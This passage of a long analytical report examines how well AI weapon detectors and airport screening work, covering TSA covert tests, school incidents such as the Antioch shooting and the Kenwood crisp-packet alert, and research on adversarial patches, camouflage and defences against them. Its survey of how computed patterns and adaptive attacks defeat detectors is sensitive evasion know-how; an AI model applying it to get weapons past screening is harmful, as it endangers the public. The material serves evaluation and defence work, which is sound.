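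That is a reasonable way to choose exercises for training, but it doesn't estimate how often a likely attack would succeed, because the mix of scenarios reflects the procedures rather than the threats. Inspection's officials said they generally don't spend resources testing well-known weaknesses, so its results aren't an average over everything an attacker might try either.

TSA agreed to all of GAO's recommendations. According to the follow-up page for GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA then reviewed its data and concluded that neither the local results nor the travelling teams' results were reliable enough for national analysis. In December 2018 it stopped using the travelling teams to check local tests. In March 2020 it introduced a replacement called Index Testing, which is run at a selection of airports and follows a detailed guide to test items and protocols. Index Testing is meant to track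 detection rates for certain items over time and find the causes of failures.

Repeating the same tests can show whether screening has improved, which the leaked figures from 2015 and 2017 can't. However, officers may learn to recognise a fixed set of items. TSA does not appear to have published any results from Index Testing.

### Findings that did not reach the people who could act on them

Covert tests can lead to better screening. TSA's analysis of its test results in early 2016 showed that X-ray operators had trouble with certain types of objects. The agency tried new procedures, such as having passengers remove larger electronics from their bags, and introduced them nationwide after detection improved in the trial.

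Covert tests can lead to fixes only if someone identifies why a failure happened. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that, after covert tests of checked baggage in 2014, auditors found TSA had no process for determining why equipment had failed. TSA also couldn't independently determine whether the explosive detection machines in its airports still met the required standard. It had spent $540 million on screening equipment for checked baggage and $11 million on training since 2009, but the tests showed no improvement. A machine may pass laboratory certification and perform worse after years of service, and an airport that can't check this will tend to blame the officers. By June 2019, TSA had dealt with four of the audit's five recommendations.

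Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the weaknesses that tests find. According to GAO's 2016 report, which Zenko discusses, TSA headquarters neither required local security directors to carry out recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they did. Zenko argues that running a red-team test and ignoring the results can be far worse than not testing. This is plausible partly because a written record of an unfixed weakness can leak, as the 2015 results did.

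In 2015, TSA created a central process for closing such weaknesses. By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine, three of them related to checkpoint or baggage screening. According to GAO's summary, the process had formally resolved none, though TSA closed one of them two years after submission, according to the full review, because the office concerned had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years.

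Three of those eight went four, five and seven months without an office in charge of fixing them. TSA officials pointed to the complexity of some threats and to changes in leadership and staff, and said they had used interim measures. GAO replied that TSA could allow more time for complicated repairs, but that it had set no deadlines at all.

The most recent inspector general's audit used red teams to test checkpoints after a change in screening procedure that DHS had announced in July 2025. The final report came out on 1 November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on internal correspondence, DHS had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people: seven in the department, three members of Congress, two in the inspector general's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders, who would have to correct the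 problem, were not among them.

The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that the restriction had kept his office from discussing the substance of the audit with TSA since 18 September 2025. Under federal rules, TSA had 90 days from the final report to state whether it agreed and what it would do. Cuffari's office sent reminders in December, February and March but had received no formal response by late March 2026.

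DHS disputes that it ignored the audit. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, testified that the department had already implemented all of the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote on 4 March that he had received no written or oral evidence of this. A spokesperson told CBS News that TSA had conducted more than 1,000 red-team tests within a year (*Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*). Without the tests' results or design, that number is little evidence of how well the checkpoints work, especially given the earlier trouble with tests that TSA ran itself.

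There are good reasons to keep the details of an unfixed weakness secret, and TSA can do so while fixing it, because it already sends its airport security directors a classified report on covert tests every month. The restrictions also hampered outside scrutiny. Senator Chuck Grassley said GAO had been unable to obtain the audit or speak to TSA staff about it.

No formal response to the audit appears to have become public by October 2026. In September, the new head of TSA, David Cummins, told CBS News in *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* that the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats. He credited new technology and layered security, but the CBS report includes no detection rates.

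## Records from systems in service

In a covert test, the testers know about the weapon. In everyday service nobody knows how many weapons come through the door, so a miss usually comes to light only when somebody uses the weapon. The two best-documented misses, a shooting in Nashville and a stabbing in Utica, New York, have ordinary explanations, although the parties dispute the details. False alarms are much better recorded, and one city's schools have thousands a day. They are also relevant to evasion, because they push staff to make a detector less sensitive or to take its alarms less seriously. No public record appears to describe anyone using a computed adversarial pattern against a weapon detector in service, but such an attack could succeed without leaving a trace.

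### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds, according to Undark. He killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. The district had bought Omnilert's gun-detection software for its security cameras, but the software raised no alarm for his pistol.

Accounts differ on why the system did not detect the gun. Musa's report for CNN, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, quotes district officials as saying the gunman was too far from the cameras, and Omnilert's chief executive as saying the gun was not visible. Omnilert later told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but the gun never came into view of those running detection. It now advises schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where feasible. The company told WPLN News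 that its system "simply was not present" in the area.

These versions describe slightly different failures. If the gun was out of every camera's view, no sensor recorded it. If it was in view but too far away, a camera may have recorded it in too few pixels for the software to use. If a camera without detection filmed it, no software analysed the footage. In each case the detector never received a usable image of the gun. But all these versions come from the vendor and the district, which both have reason to prefer a gap in coverage to a failure of the software they sold or bought. The stored footage and the software's scores would show whether the software failed.

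Gizmodo reports that the system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived later, so it was running that day. But officers responding to a shooting are likely to have their guns drawn, and a drawn gun is the easiest for a camera to detect.

A survivor who was grazed by a bullet has sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. According to Futurism, he alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about limitations that could cause failures in an emergency, and he cites advertising that promised to detect a weapon "before a shot is fired". Omnilert says that nothing malfunctioned. Both could be right, since software can work as designed and still not do what its advertising promised. A miss rate per armed person would include the Antioch gunman, but one calculated only on images of visible guns would not.

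The same problem would arise with many other attackers. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that people usually keep a gun in a bag or under a jacket until shortly before they use it. Omnilert's chief executive said the system starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of a detection in most cases. Even if the software had spotted the gun at the first shot, the Antioch shooting might have been over before that response started. The school has since started installing Evolv scanners, which screen for concealed weapons at the door.

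### The knife at Proctor High School

Evolv scanners had already missed a weapon at another school in October 2022, when a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica carried a hunting knife through one in his backpack and later stabbed a schoolmate.

The injured student sued in November 2023. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that his lawyers say the scanner failed to find the knife and Evolv had deceived the district about what the scanner could detect. They also say that Evolv and its contractor didn't train staff properly, that school employees ignored the training materials, and that the city police operating the equipment didn't understand its limits. Evolv declined to comment on the case.

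This makes the cause harder to determine than at Antioch. The FTC describes the knife as seven inches long, so a scanner that senses metal almost certainly registered something. The classifier may have judged the signal harmless, perhaps because other metal in the backpack had mixed with it, or the operators may have set the sensitivity too low for such a knife. It is also possible that the alarm sounded and somebody let the student through, which would not be a detector miss. The FTC's complaint alleges that the scanner failed to detect the knife, which is easy to believe because the same product missed large knives in the stadium test. No public document seems to include the scanner's log from that morning.

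KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the false-alarm rate doubled to 50% after the sensitivity was increased. If so, the scanner was already stopping about one harmless student in four when it missed the knife. Nobody seems to have reported whether the higher setting would have detected it. The district then shelved the $3.7 million system and went back to ordinary metal detectors.

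NBC Chicago found two more stabbings at schools in districts that use Evolv, one in Columbus, Ohio, in April 2023 and one in Buffalo, New York, in 2024. These are weaker evidence of detector misses, because the Columbus stabbing came only two months after the district signed its contract, and a knife can enter a school through a door without a scanner.

### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

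On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was holding a bag of Doritos while waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly armed, with 90% confidence according to a later lawsuit, and the company's reviewers approved the image and passed it on. Omnilert's spokesperson says in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* that the image closely resembled a gun.

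The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety managers and a police official cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Officers with guns drawn handcuffed the student. The lawsuit says they handcuffed and searched all four teenagers, while CBS News reports that they searched only one.

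Maryland's Inspector General for Education published an investigation the following month. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account. The principal had opened the alert from a text message on a phone, paused the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. This view could easily have hidden the message that cancelled the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them police. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it. The inspector recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year.

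Omnilert had blamed the false alarm partly on how the light fell on the crisp packet. The inspector concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand, which was near his hip at a slight angle, with something sticking out past the fingers. A false-alarm test using a hundred snack packets on a table would not have found this problem, because it came from how a person held the object.

The inspector also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Black student's grandfather rejects this finding. The inspector's reasoning doesn't settle the question, because a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more errors on one group than on another. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether this one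 does.

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector also found that 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, a figure that has been widely quoted. The Banner reports more narrowly that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. An alert about a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol might need no call, even though the software was right, or nearly right, to raise it. The share of false alerts is probably high, but these figures don't establish that.

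The records also don't give a false-alarm rate, which requires a count of the harmless scenes the cameras filmed. The district has 9,500 cameras. If they had produced, for example, 5,000 alerts in two years, staff would have had to review about seven a day, even though each camera would have averaged only one alert about every four years.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, lists the police, the school board, the principal and Omnilert among the defendants. The students want damages and an order barring the schools from using the system until training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on the claims.

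### A clarinet, and sensors that use Wi-Fi

In December 2025, software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, flagged a student with a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's human check apparently failed. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "pretending to have a weapon", which suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a gun.

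The vendor's reviewers approved false detections at Kenwood and in Florida. Two cases can't show how often reviewers err, since reviewers may reject thousands of false detections that the public never hears about. But the cases do show why a human reviewer is not a fully independent check. The reviewer sees the same footage that the software analyzed, so if the angle or the light makes a clarinet look like a rifle, both may make the same mistake.

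A trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania used Wi-Fi sensing. Small devices near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. The system comes from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Installation began in December 2025, and the school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026 but then put the launch on hold, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

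The school hoped for 95% accuracy, and the superintendent said that the system was "not near" it. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment. That is a fair defence, and the school found the problem before relying on the system. But 95% accuracy was a poor target. If one student in 10,000 carries a weapon, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A system that is right about 95% of harmless students would still stop 50 of every 1,000 of them each morning. The school needed separate targets for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

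### Why the New York pilot gives no miss rate

In 2024, New York City tried Evolv scanners at subway stations. The police reported 2,749 searches, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of searches were false alarms, and about 9% of alarms led to a knife.

Nobody knows how many weapons passengers were carrying, so neither the 12 knives found nor the absence of guns shows whether the scanner works. About 2,620 people raised no alarm, and any of them might have had a knife. This table shows how the miss rate for knives would change with the number that got through. The police would have reported the same results in each case.

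| Knives that raised no alarm (unknown) | Knives carried in total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 48 | 60 | 80% |

The position is worse for guns. Either no passenger had one, so the scanner had nothing to detect, or the scanner missed 100% of them.

Searching some of the people who raised no alarm would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the police had picked 300 of them at random and found no knives, there could still, with 95% confidence, have been up to about 25 knives among the 2,620, a miss rate of about two-thirds. Sending testers through with known weapons gives a far better estimate for the same effort.

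The 4% is also far lower than the 50% in Utica, although the product is the same. Students carry more laptops and binders than most passengers, which probably explains part of the difference. The New York scanners may also have run at a less sensitive setting, which would also have made them miss more weapons.

Other claims about systems in service have the same gap. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but the number it missed is unknown.

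### How false alarms lead to misses

The operating threshold is the most direct link between false alarms and misses. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* describes a pilot at two Florida high schools that the district ended after ten days because of long queues and too many false alarms. The district reported that it had needed to adjust the scanners' sensitivity. Turning the sensitivity down is the quickest way to reduce false alarms, but it lets more weapons through unless the vendor also improves the classifier.

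If the lawsuit is right about the 90% confidence, the district could have prevented the Kenwood alert only by setting the threshold above 0.9. Many real guns, seen from a distance or partly covered by a hand, would probably score lower than that, and the system would miss them. A high threshold also makes evasion easier, as the outdoor test of the camouflaged car suggested.

Even with the threshold unchanged, people may come to expect every alarm to be false. Baltimore City's public schools, a separate district from Kenwood's, run Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, about 14,000 students enter each morning and about 30% of entries trigger an alert, nearly always for things like laptops and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 750,000 in a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons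 in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. The system may be a deterrent, as a school official called it, but the record would be the same if few students had ever brought weapons or if the scanners had missed the ones they brought.

A guard who has cleared thousands of laptops has good reason to expect that the next alert is a laptop too. Under the formula for covert tests, if a scanner misses 10% of weapons and guards wrongly clear 5% of the rest, 14.5% get in. If the guards grow careless and wrongly clear 30%, the share rises to 37% with the same scanner.

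There is less evidence for this second link. None of the school cases clearly shows a guard letting a real weapon through after too many false alarms, although the allegations about operators in Utica leave that possibility open. The records do show that the conditions for it exist, and that districts respond to false alarms by changing settings, ending pilots or replacing equipment.

### Whether anyone has used a computed pattern

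As far as public accounts show, none of the incidents described here involved a computed adversarial pattern or object, and no other documented incident appears to have involved one. At Antioch the gun was reportedly out of the detector's view, and in Utica the knife was in a backpack. Neither attacker needed a computed attack, which is some reason to think such attacks are rare.

The lack of reported evasions is not strong evidence that they are rare, because incident records capture false alarms far more often than successful evasions. A false alarm leaves a stored image, a log entry and often a complaint from a parent. A successful evasion triggers no alert, and if the person never uses the weapon, nobody has a reason to review the footage. If only 1% of successful evasions became public, there would be about a 60% chance that the public would hear of none out of fifty.

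Even when investigators know that a detector missed a weapon, they may not be able to tell why. To identify an adversarial pattern as the cause, they would have to keep the object or clothing that carried it, get the original images and scores from the vendor, and think to test whether the pattern had lowered the score. In Utica, more than a year after the stabbing, the parties had not agreed on whether the scanner or its operators were at fault. A subtle computed attack would be harder to recognise than either kind of fault, and investigators could easily record it as an ordinary miss.

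## Tests of defences

Software defences can restore much of the detection accuracy lost to adversarial patterns, in some tests with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But most tests used attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence, and most measured how well detectors find people, not weapons. The main exception is X-Adv, which tested countermeasures on X-ray images of knives and scissors and found that the best recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A second sensor may help more than any of these defences, but only if it tends to miss different weapons from the first.

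### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence is to add attacked images, labelled with the correct boxes, to the detector's training data so that it learns to find the object anyway. The full version, adversarial training, computes new attacks against the detector as it learns. *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for this purpose, explains that a patch against an object detector could be almost anywhere in the image, so computing a new one at every step takes too long to be practical.

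Liu and colleagues, the X-Adv team, tested two kinds of extra training on X-ray detectors. The first took less computation because it didn't involve computing an attack. They pasted simple coloured patches that looked like stray objects into extra training images. The second used adversarial objects from their own attack. The table gives mAP out of 100, before and after the extra training.

| Training added | Test | Detector | Clean scans | Attacked scans |
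|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patches | Digital | DOAM | 74.1 → 73.9 | 23.1 → 46.7 |
| Simple patches | Physical | DOAM | 91.4 → 90.6 | 33.2 → 51.2 |
| Adversarial objects | Digital | SSD | 72.2 → 73.5 | 19.2 → 53.5 |

Adding simple patches to the training images doubled DOAM's score in the digital test and lowered its score on clean scans by less than a point. The original detector was therefore probably weak partly because it had never seen odd shapes near a knife. Any vendor could train its detector this way.

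The team also tested adversarial training in the physical setting, where the retrained detector scored 91.1 on clean scans and 59.2 under attack. The 59.2 is an average across items whose scores differed widely, including 89.2 for scissors and 17.5 for utility knives.

Training on a different kind of attack helped little. Under the X-Adv attack, an SSD detector trained on faint digital changes to the pixels scored 20 for folding knives, compared with 24 for the same detector with no defence.

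None of these figures is a miss rate, and the X-Adv team reported no false-alarm rate for the retrained detectors. It is also unclear whether the team computed new objects against each retrained detector, as a determined attacker would. The team's tests remain the best-documented evidence on defences for baggage. Hossain and colleagues cite the attack as a reason to build X-ray detectors that tolerate realistic physical changes.

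### Finding and removing suspicious patches

A second group of defences leaves the detector unchanged and uses a separate program to clean the image first. The program looks for regions that seem out of place and blanks or repaints them.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such defences under the same conditions. They computed 94 patches in white-box attacks on 11 detectors and pasted them into photographs, producing 94,000 images. This table gives the average precision for people, out of 100, for five of the defences.

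| Defence | Average over all detectors | Lowest score in any test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | Not given |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The three best defences perform almost equally on average, but their worst-case results differ by up to 15 points. The worst case matters more when an attacker can choose the patch. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet left the fewest people hidden. So if a vendor claims to detect 95% of patches, a buyer still can't tell how many weapons would raise an alarm.

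With NAPGuard in place, the detectors scored about 80 against both a noise-like patch and a natural-looking one. The defence added 43 points against the noise-like patch and only 8 against the natural-looking one, mostly because the natural-looking patch was a much weaker attack and left less to recover.

Unfamiliar patches are a more serious problem. With SAC, average precision was only 4 against one patch type that was missing from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which also lacked that type, the score rose to 71. The same retraining raised the score for another defence, Adyolo, only from 18 to 22 on that patch.

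*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) redraws the whole image using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained on ordinary photographs. It does this in two passes, each covering alternate squares of a checkerboard. The program then compares the result with the original and keeps the redrawn version only where the two differ most. An adversarial patch tends to change a lot because the generator replaces it with something more ordinary.

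DisPatch was tested on 288 photographs of people with three detectors and three attacks. On average, the attacks reduced mAP from 93.9 to 68.6, and DisPatch brought it back to 89.3. On clean photographs, mAP rose slightly, to 95.1. The benefit was smaller for average recall, which the attacks cut from 71.8% to 62.7% and DisPatch raised only to 66.7%. DisPatch also lowered recall on clean photographs by about a point. Average recall includes strict requirements for where the box lies, so it isn't one minus the miss rate, but it suggests that the mAP result overstates the defence's benefit.

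In a physical test of the DisPatch defence, a person wore a printed patch indoors and outdoors. The attack counted as a success in any frame where the detector produced no correct box with confidence above 0.9. Against YOLOv3, the success rate was 80% to 100% with no defence and 17% to 26% with DisPatch. There are no results for the same person without a patch, so some of the detector's remaining failures may be due to the high threshold rather than the patch.

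### What cleaning an image can cost

These clean-image scores come from photographs that all contain people, so they don't measure changes in the false-alarm rate in a school corridor where almost every frame is harmless.

Some defences could increase false detections. Ma and colleagues used 873 photographs of patches designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. DisPatch cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 25%, but with SAC the rate for one detector rose from 32% to 44%. PAD blacked out the patches correctly in some examples, but the detectors then reported the black areas as objects.

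Cleaning can also remove the object the detector is meant to find. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, PAD did worse than many weaker defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. The risk may be greater with guns, because removing a patch from a gun could remove most of the gun, whereas removing a patch that covers part of a person leaves plenty of the person visible. None of these experiments used a gun detector, so the size of this effect is unknown.

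Defences can also be slow. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image in one study and over a minute in the other. DisPatch took 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. Ma and colleagues suggest using it to analyse recordings after an event, which is too late for a weapon alarm.

Software can also flag an image that looks tampered with, so that a person can open the bag. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to do this for X-ray scans and tested it on a newer form of attack. It classified only 57% to 77% of scans correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise. Yet when an attacked scan was compared with a clean one, the classifier gave the attacked scan the higher score at least 96% of the time. It could tell the scans apart, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. A site could adjust the threshold if it had examples of that attack, but it would first have to know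 the attack existed.

### Guarantees for patches of limited size

All the defences so far are empirical, meaning they worked against the attacks used to test them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) can guarantee that some objects will be detected despite an adversarial patch. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked, so that the mask in at least one copy covers the whole patch. The patch has no effect in that copy, so an ordinary detector can find the object there if enough of it is still visible. A separate procedure checks each object in a test set and certifies it if the system would find it whatever the patch looked like. The share of certified objects is a lower limit on performance against any patch that meets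 the method's assumptions, even if its designer knows how the defence works.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker improves certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods, with a loss of 1% on clean images. Ma and colleagues later found a larger loss on the two detectors where they could use it. The detectors' average mAP on clean images fell from 95.4 to 90.1 with ObjectSeeker. Under attack, it was 70.4 without the defence and 49.7 with it.

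Ma and colleagues attribute ObjectSeeker's poor result to its threat model, which assumes one patch per image, because they put a patch on every person. This may not be the full explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker worked almost as well against two patches as against one. It raised YOLOv3's average precision for people from 32 to 69 with one patch and from 30 to 69 with two. The two teams used different patches and settings, and nobody seems to have worked out which difference mattered.

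NutNet scored 87 in the same one-patch test, 18 points more than ObjectSeeker, but it offers no guarantee. A buyer may reasonably prefer the higher score if attacks are likely to be crude. ObjectSeeker's guarantee matters more against a capable attacker who studies the system, but only if the attack stays within the guarantee's limits. It doesn't cover camouflage over a whole outfit or a gun in a bag.

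### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise a pattern against both the defence and the detector. Older patches were not designed to get past the defence, so testing with them only measures how well it works against attackers who don't know about it.

SAC raised the average precision for people from 31 to 61 in the ordinary benchmark, but Zheng and colleagues found it "easily bypassed" when they designed attacks with knowledge of each defence. They show the loss in a chart without giving figures. PAD held up much better. They attribute this partly to its complexity, which makes it hard to calculate which change to a pattern would help the attacker.

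This protection is fragile because another attacker may find a way to do the calculation or manage without it. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on adaptive attacks titled *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. Gradients are the results of this calculation.

Results for a defence called Jedi show how hard it is to establish whether a defence works. Zheng and colleagues rate it as relatively robust. *SpaNN* (2025), which introduces another patch detector, reports that an adaptive attack reduced patch detection by Jedi and a similar method, Themis, much more than their developers had reported, even though the attack wasn't designed against either.

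Both findings could be correct, because Zheng and colleagues measured whether the detector found the person, while the *SpaNN* experiment measured whether the defence detected the patch. The stealthy patches in that experiment were also worse at hiding people. A defence can therefore be useful even if attackers can evade it, provided that evading it forces them to use a weaker pattern. For a weapon detector, the test should count how many weapons raise no alarm under the adaptive attack.

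Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch is also robust to adaptive attacks, but they designed those attacks themselves. The developers of Jedi and Themis had also run such tests on their own defences. An outside team has more reason to keep looking for an attack that succeeds.

### RAND's study of military detectors

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, examined whether anyone could carry out such attacks in practice. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply. They found that these attacks require a lot of knowledge and that ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better.

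The study's main physical test used a Jeep, a camera drone and printed patches designed with full knowledge of three vehicle detectors. In the digital version, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they interfered with the detectors when the drone flew low but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

Many of the study's other experiments were digital and white-box, meaning that the attacker could edit the image directly and knew the model. The researchers describe this as the best case for the attacker. A failed attack is therefore more informative than a successful one, because it will probably fail in the field too, whereas a success gives only an upper estimate of how well the attack would work there.

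In one such experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of a simple image classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker without the model's design or training data still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret made the attack harder but was a weak defence by itself.

The study also compared a computed attack with ordinary interference. A speaker-recognition system was right 82% of the time on untouched recordings and 70% of the time after the attack. Lowering the sampling rate of the recordings reduced its accuracy to 32%.

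In a simulated radar test, reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's mAP from 57 to 32, and retraining with reflectors present brought it back to 56. This recovery was better than the X-Adv team's, but the reflectors were a simple, predictable attack, and the radar researchers did not let the attacker adapt to the retrained detector.

The conclusion about patches doesn't transfer easily to a school or an arena. A military drone may film from kilometres away, but an entrance camera may be only a few metres from the person. The patches in the Jeep test also came from a 2019 method. The computed clothing described earlier kept most of its effect on real wearers. The finding that ordinary methods are often easier probably applies to weapon detectors too.

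### When a second sensor or view helps

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor, because a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool radar. They didn't test this in an experiment. The benefit depends on how often the sensors miss the same things. If the first sensor has a miss rate *m*₁ and an alarm from either one is enough, the combined miss rate is:

$$M = m_1 \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

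Suppose one sensor misses 10% of weapons and a second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 20% of the weapons that got past the first, so only 2% of all weapons go undetected. If it instead misses 90% of those weapons, 9% go undetected and the second sensor adds very little. False alarms add up in either case. Two sensors that each independently stop 5% of harmless people would together stop almost 10%.

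Requiring both sensors to agree lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.25% but raises the miss rate to 28%, assuming their errors are independent.

Sensors that work separately can still make related errors, because some weapons are hard for both to detect. If half of all weapons are easy, with a 1% miss rate on each sensor, and half are hard, with a 40% miss rate, each sensor misses 20.5% overall. Multiplying the two averages suggests that 4% of weapons would get past both sensors, but the true figure is 8%. For hard weapons it is 16%, which is the rate that applies when someone deliberately chooses one.

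A camera and a metal-sensing scanner measure different things, so a printed pattern should affect only the camera. Two cameras with the same software share most of their weaknesses, and how much a second camera angle would help depends on the pattern. In the earlier clothing results, the AdvCaT pattern worked only 19.6% of the time from its worst angle, so if one of two cameras were at that angle, both would miss the figure at most 19.6% of the time. The AdvTiles camouflage worked more than 95% of the time from every angle, so both cameras would miss the figure at least 90% of the time, wherever they were placed.

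The same applies to successive frames from one camera. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack worked in 99% of frames, a detector watching video would still find the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. They state that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. In practice, a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

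More sensors also don't help if the software combines their data badly. Zhang and colleagues discuss an accident that involved no attempt to fool the sensors, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier track each time. US accident investigators reported that a later version, which kept this history, would have prevented the collision.

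### What human reviewers can catch

People who check alerts can remove false alarms, although at Kenwood High School they approved one. To catch missed weapons, they have to look at images that raised no alarm, as screeners who view every bag do. Staff who check a random 1% of the bags that raised no alarm will see about 1% of the missed weapons. Such checks are more useful for discovering that an attack is under way. Zhang and colleagues note that defenders can often retrain the software quickly against an attack they know about, but that attacks which hide objects are designed to go unnoticed.

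How much a human reviewer adds depends on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. A computed pattern that lowers a detector's score usually leaves the object visible to a person, so a reviewer who sees the image has a good chance of noticing it. Clutter in an X-ray image, however, obscures a knife for both the screener and the software. Human review of all images is therefore likely to be a stronger defence against adversarial patterns than against ordinary concealment. Zheng and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested only software, so their results do not measure this effect.

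## Designing an evaluation programme

A good evaluation programme starts with a written description of the attacker and a fixed operating threshold. Testers then try increasingly capable attacks, first on image files, then with real objects and finally at the working checkpoint. A named person must fix the weaknesses they find. No published standard appears to fully cover deliberate evasion of weapon detectors, so buyers have to assemble a programme from general guidance on machine-learning security, the experience of covert testing and ordinary statistics.

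### Describing the attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and these three headings make a good outline for a threat model.

An attacker may want to stop a system from serving its users, make it give wrong results, or extract information about the model or its training data. Getting a weapon past a detector, which NIST calls evasion, is an attack of the second kind. The other two also matter, because an attacker could close a school entrance by setting off repeated false alarms, or reconstruct a vendor's model and then use white-box attacks against it.

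Two of the six capabilities in the taxonomy apply directly at a checkpoint. The attacker controls what passes the sensor and may also have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the results. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Walking through a school scanner that often would attract attention, but a group that owned the same scanner could make that many queries in private. A display that shows confidence scores also gives an attacker more information than a plain alarm light.

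The remaining capabilities mostly involve tampering with the vendor's training data, model or code. A site cannot test for this reliably, because a tampered model may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger. The buyer should ask the vendor where its training data and any ready-made models came from.

The table shows four attackers that a threat model might include.

| Attacker | Knows | Can try | Tests needed |
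|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a knife | That there is a scanner | Once | Ordinary clutter, improvised concealment |
| Regular visitor | When the alarm tends to sound | A few times, at some risk | Improvised concealment, changed after each alarm |
| Group with public models | How such detectors generally work | Once or twice on site | Transferred patterns or objects |
| Group with the same product | Its responses, perhaps its internals | Many times in private | Adaptive attacks |

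The number of attempts can matter as much as the attacker's skill. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. Few attackers would get ten attempts at a checkpoint that detains people after an alarm, but a group rehearsing in private could make as many as it liked.

A school might reasonably test only for the first two attackers and rely on a laboratory for the others. An airport authority should cover all four.

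### Fixing the threshold and the pass marks

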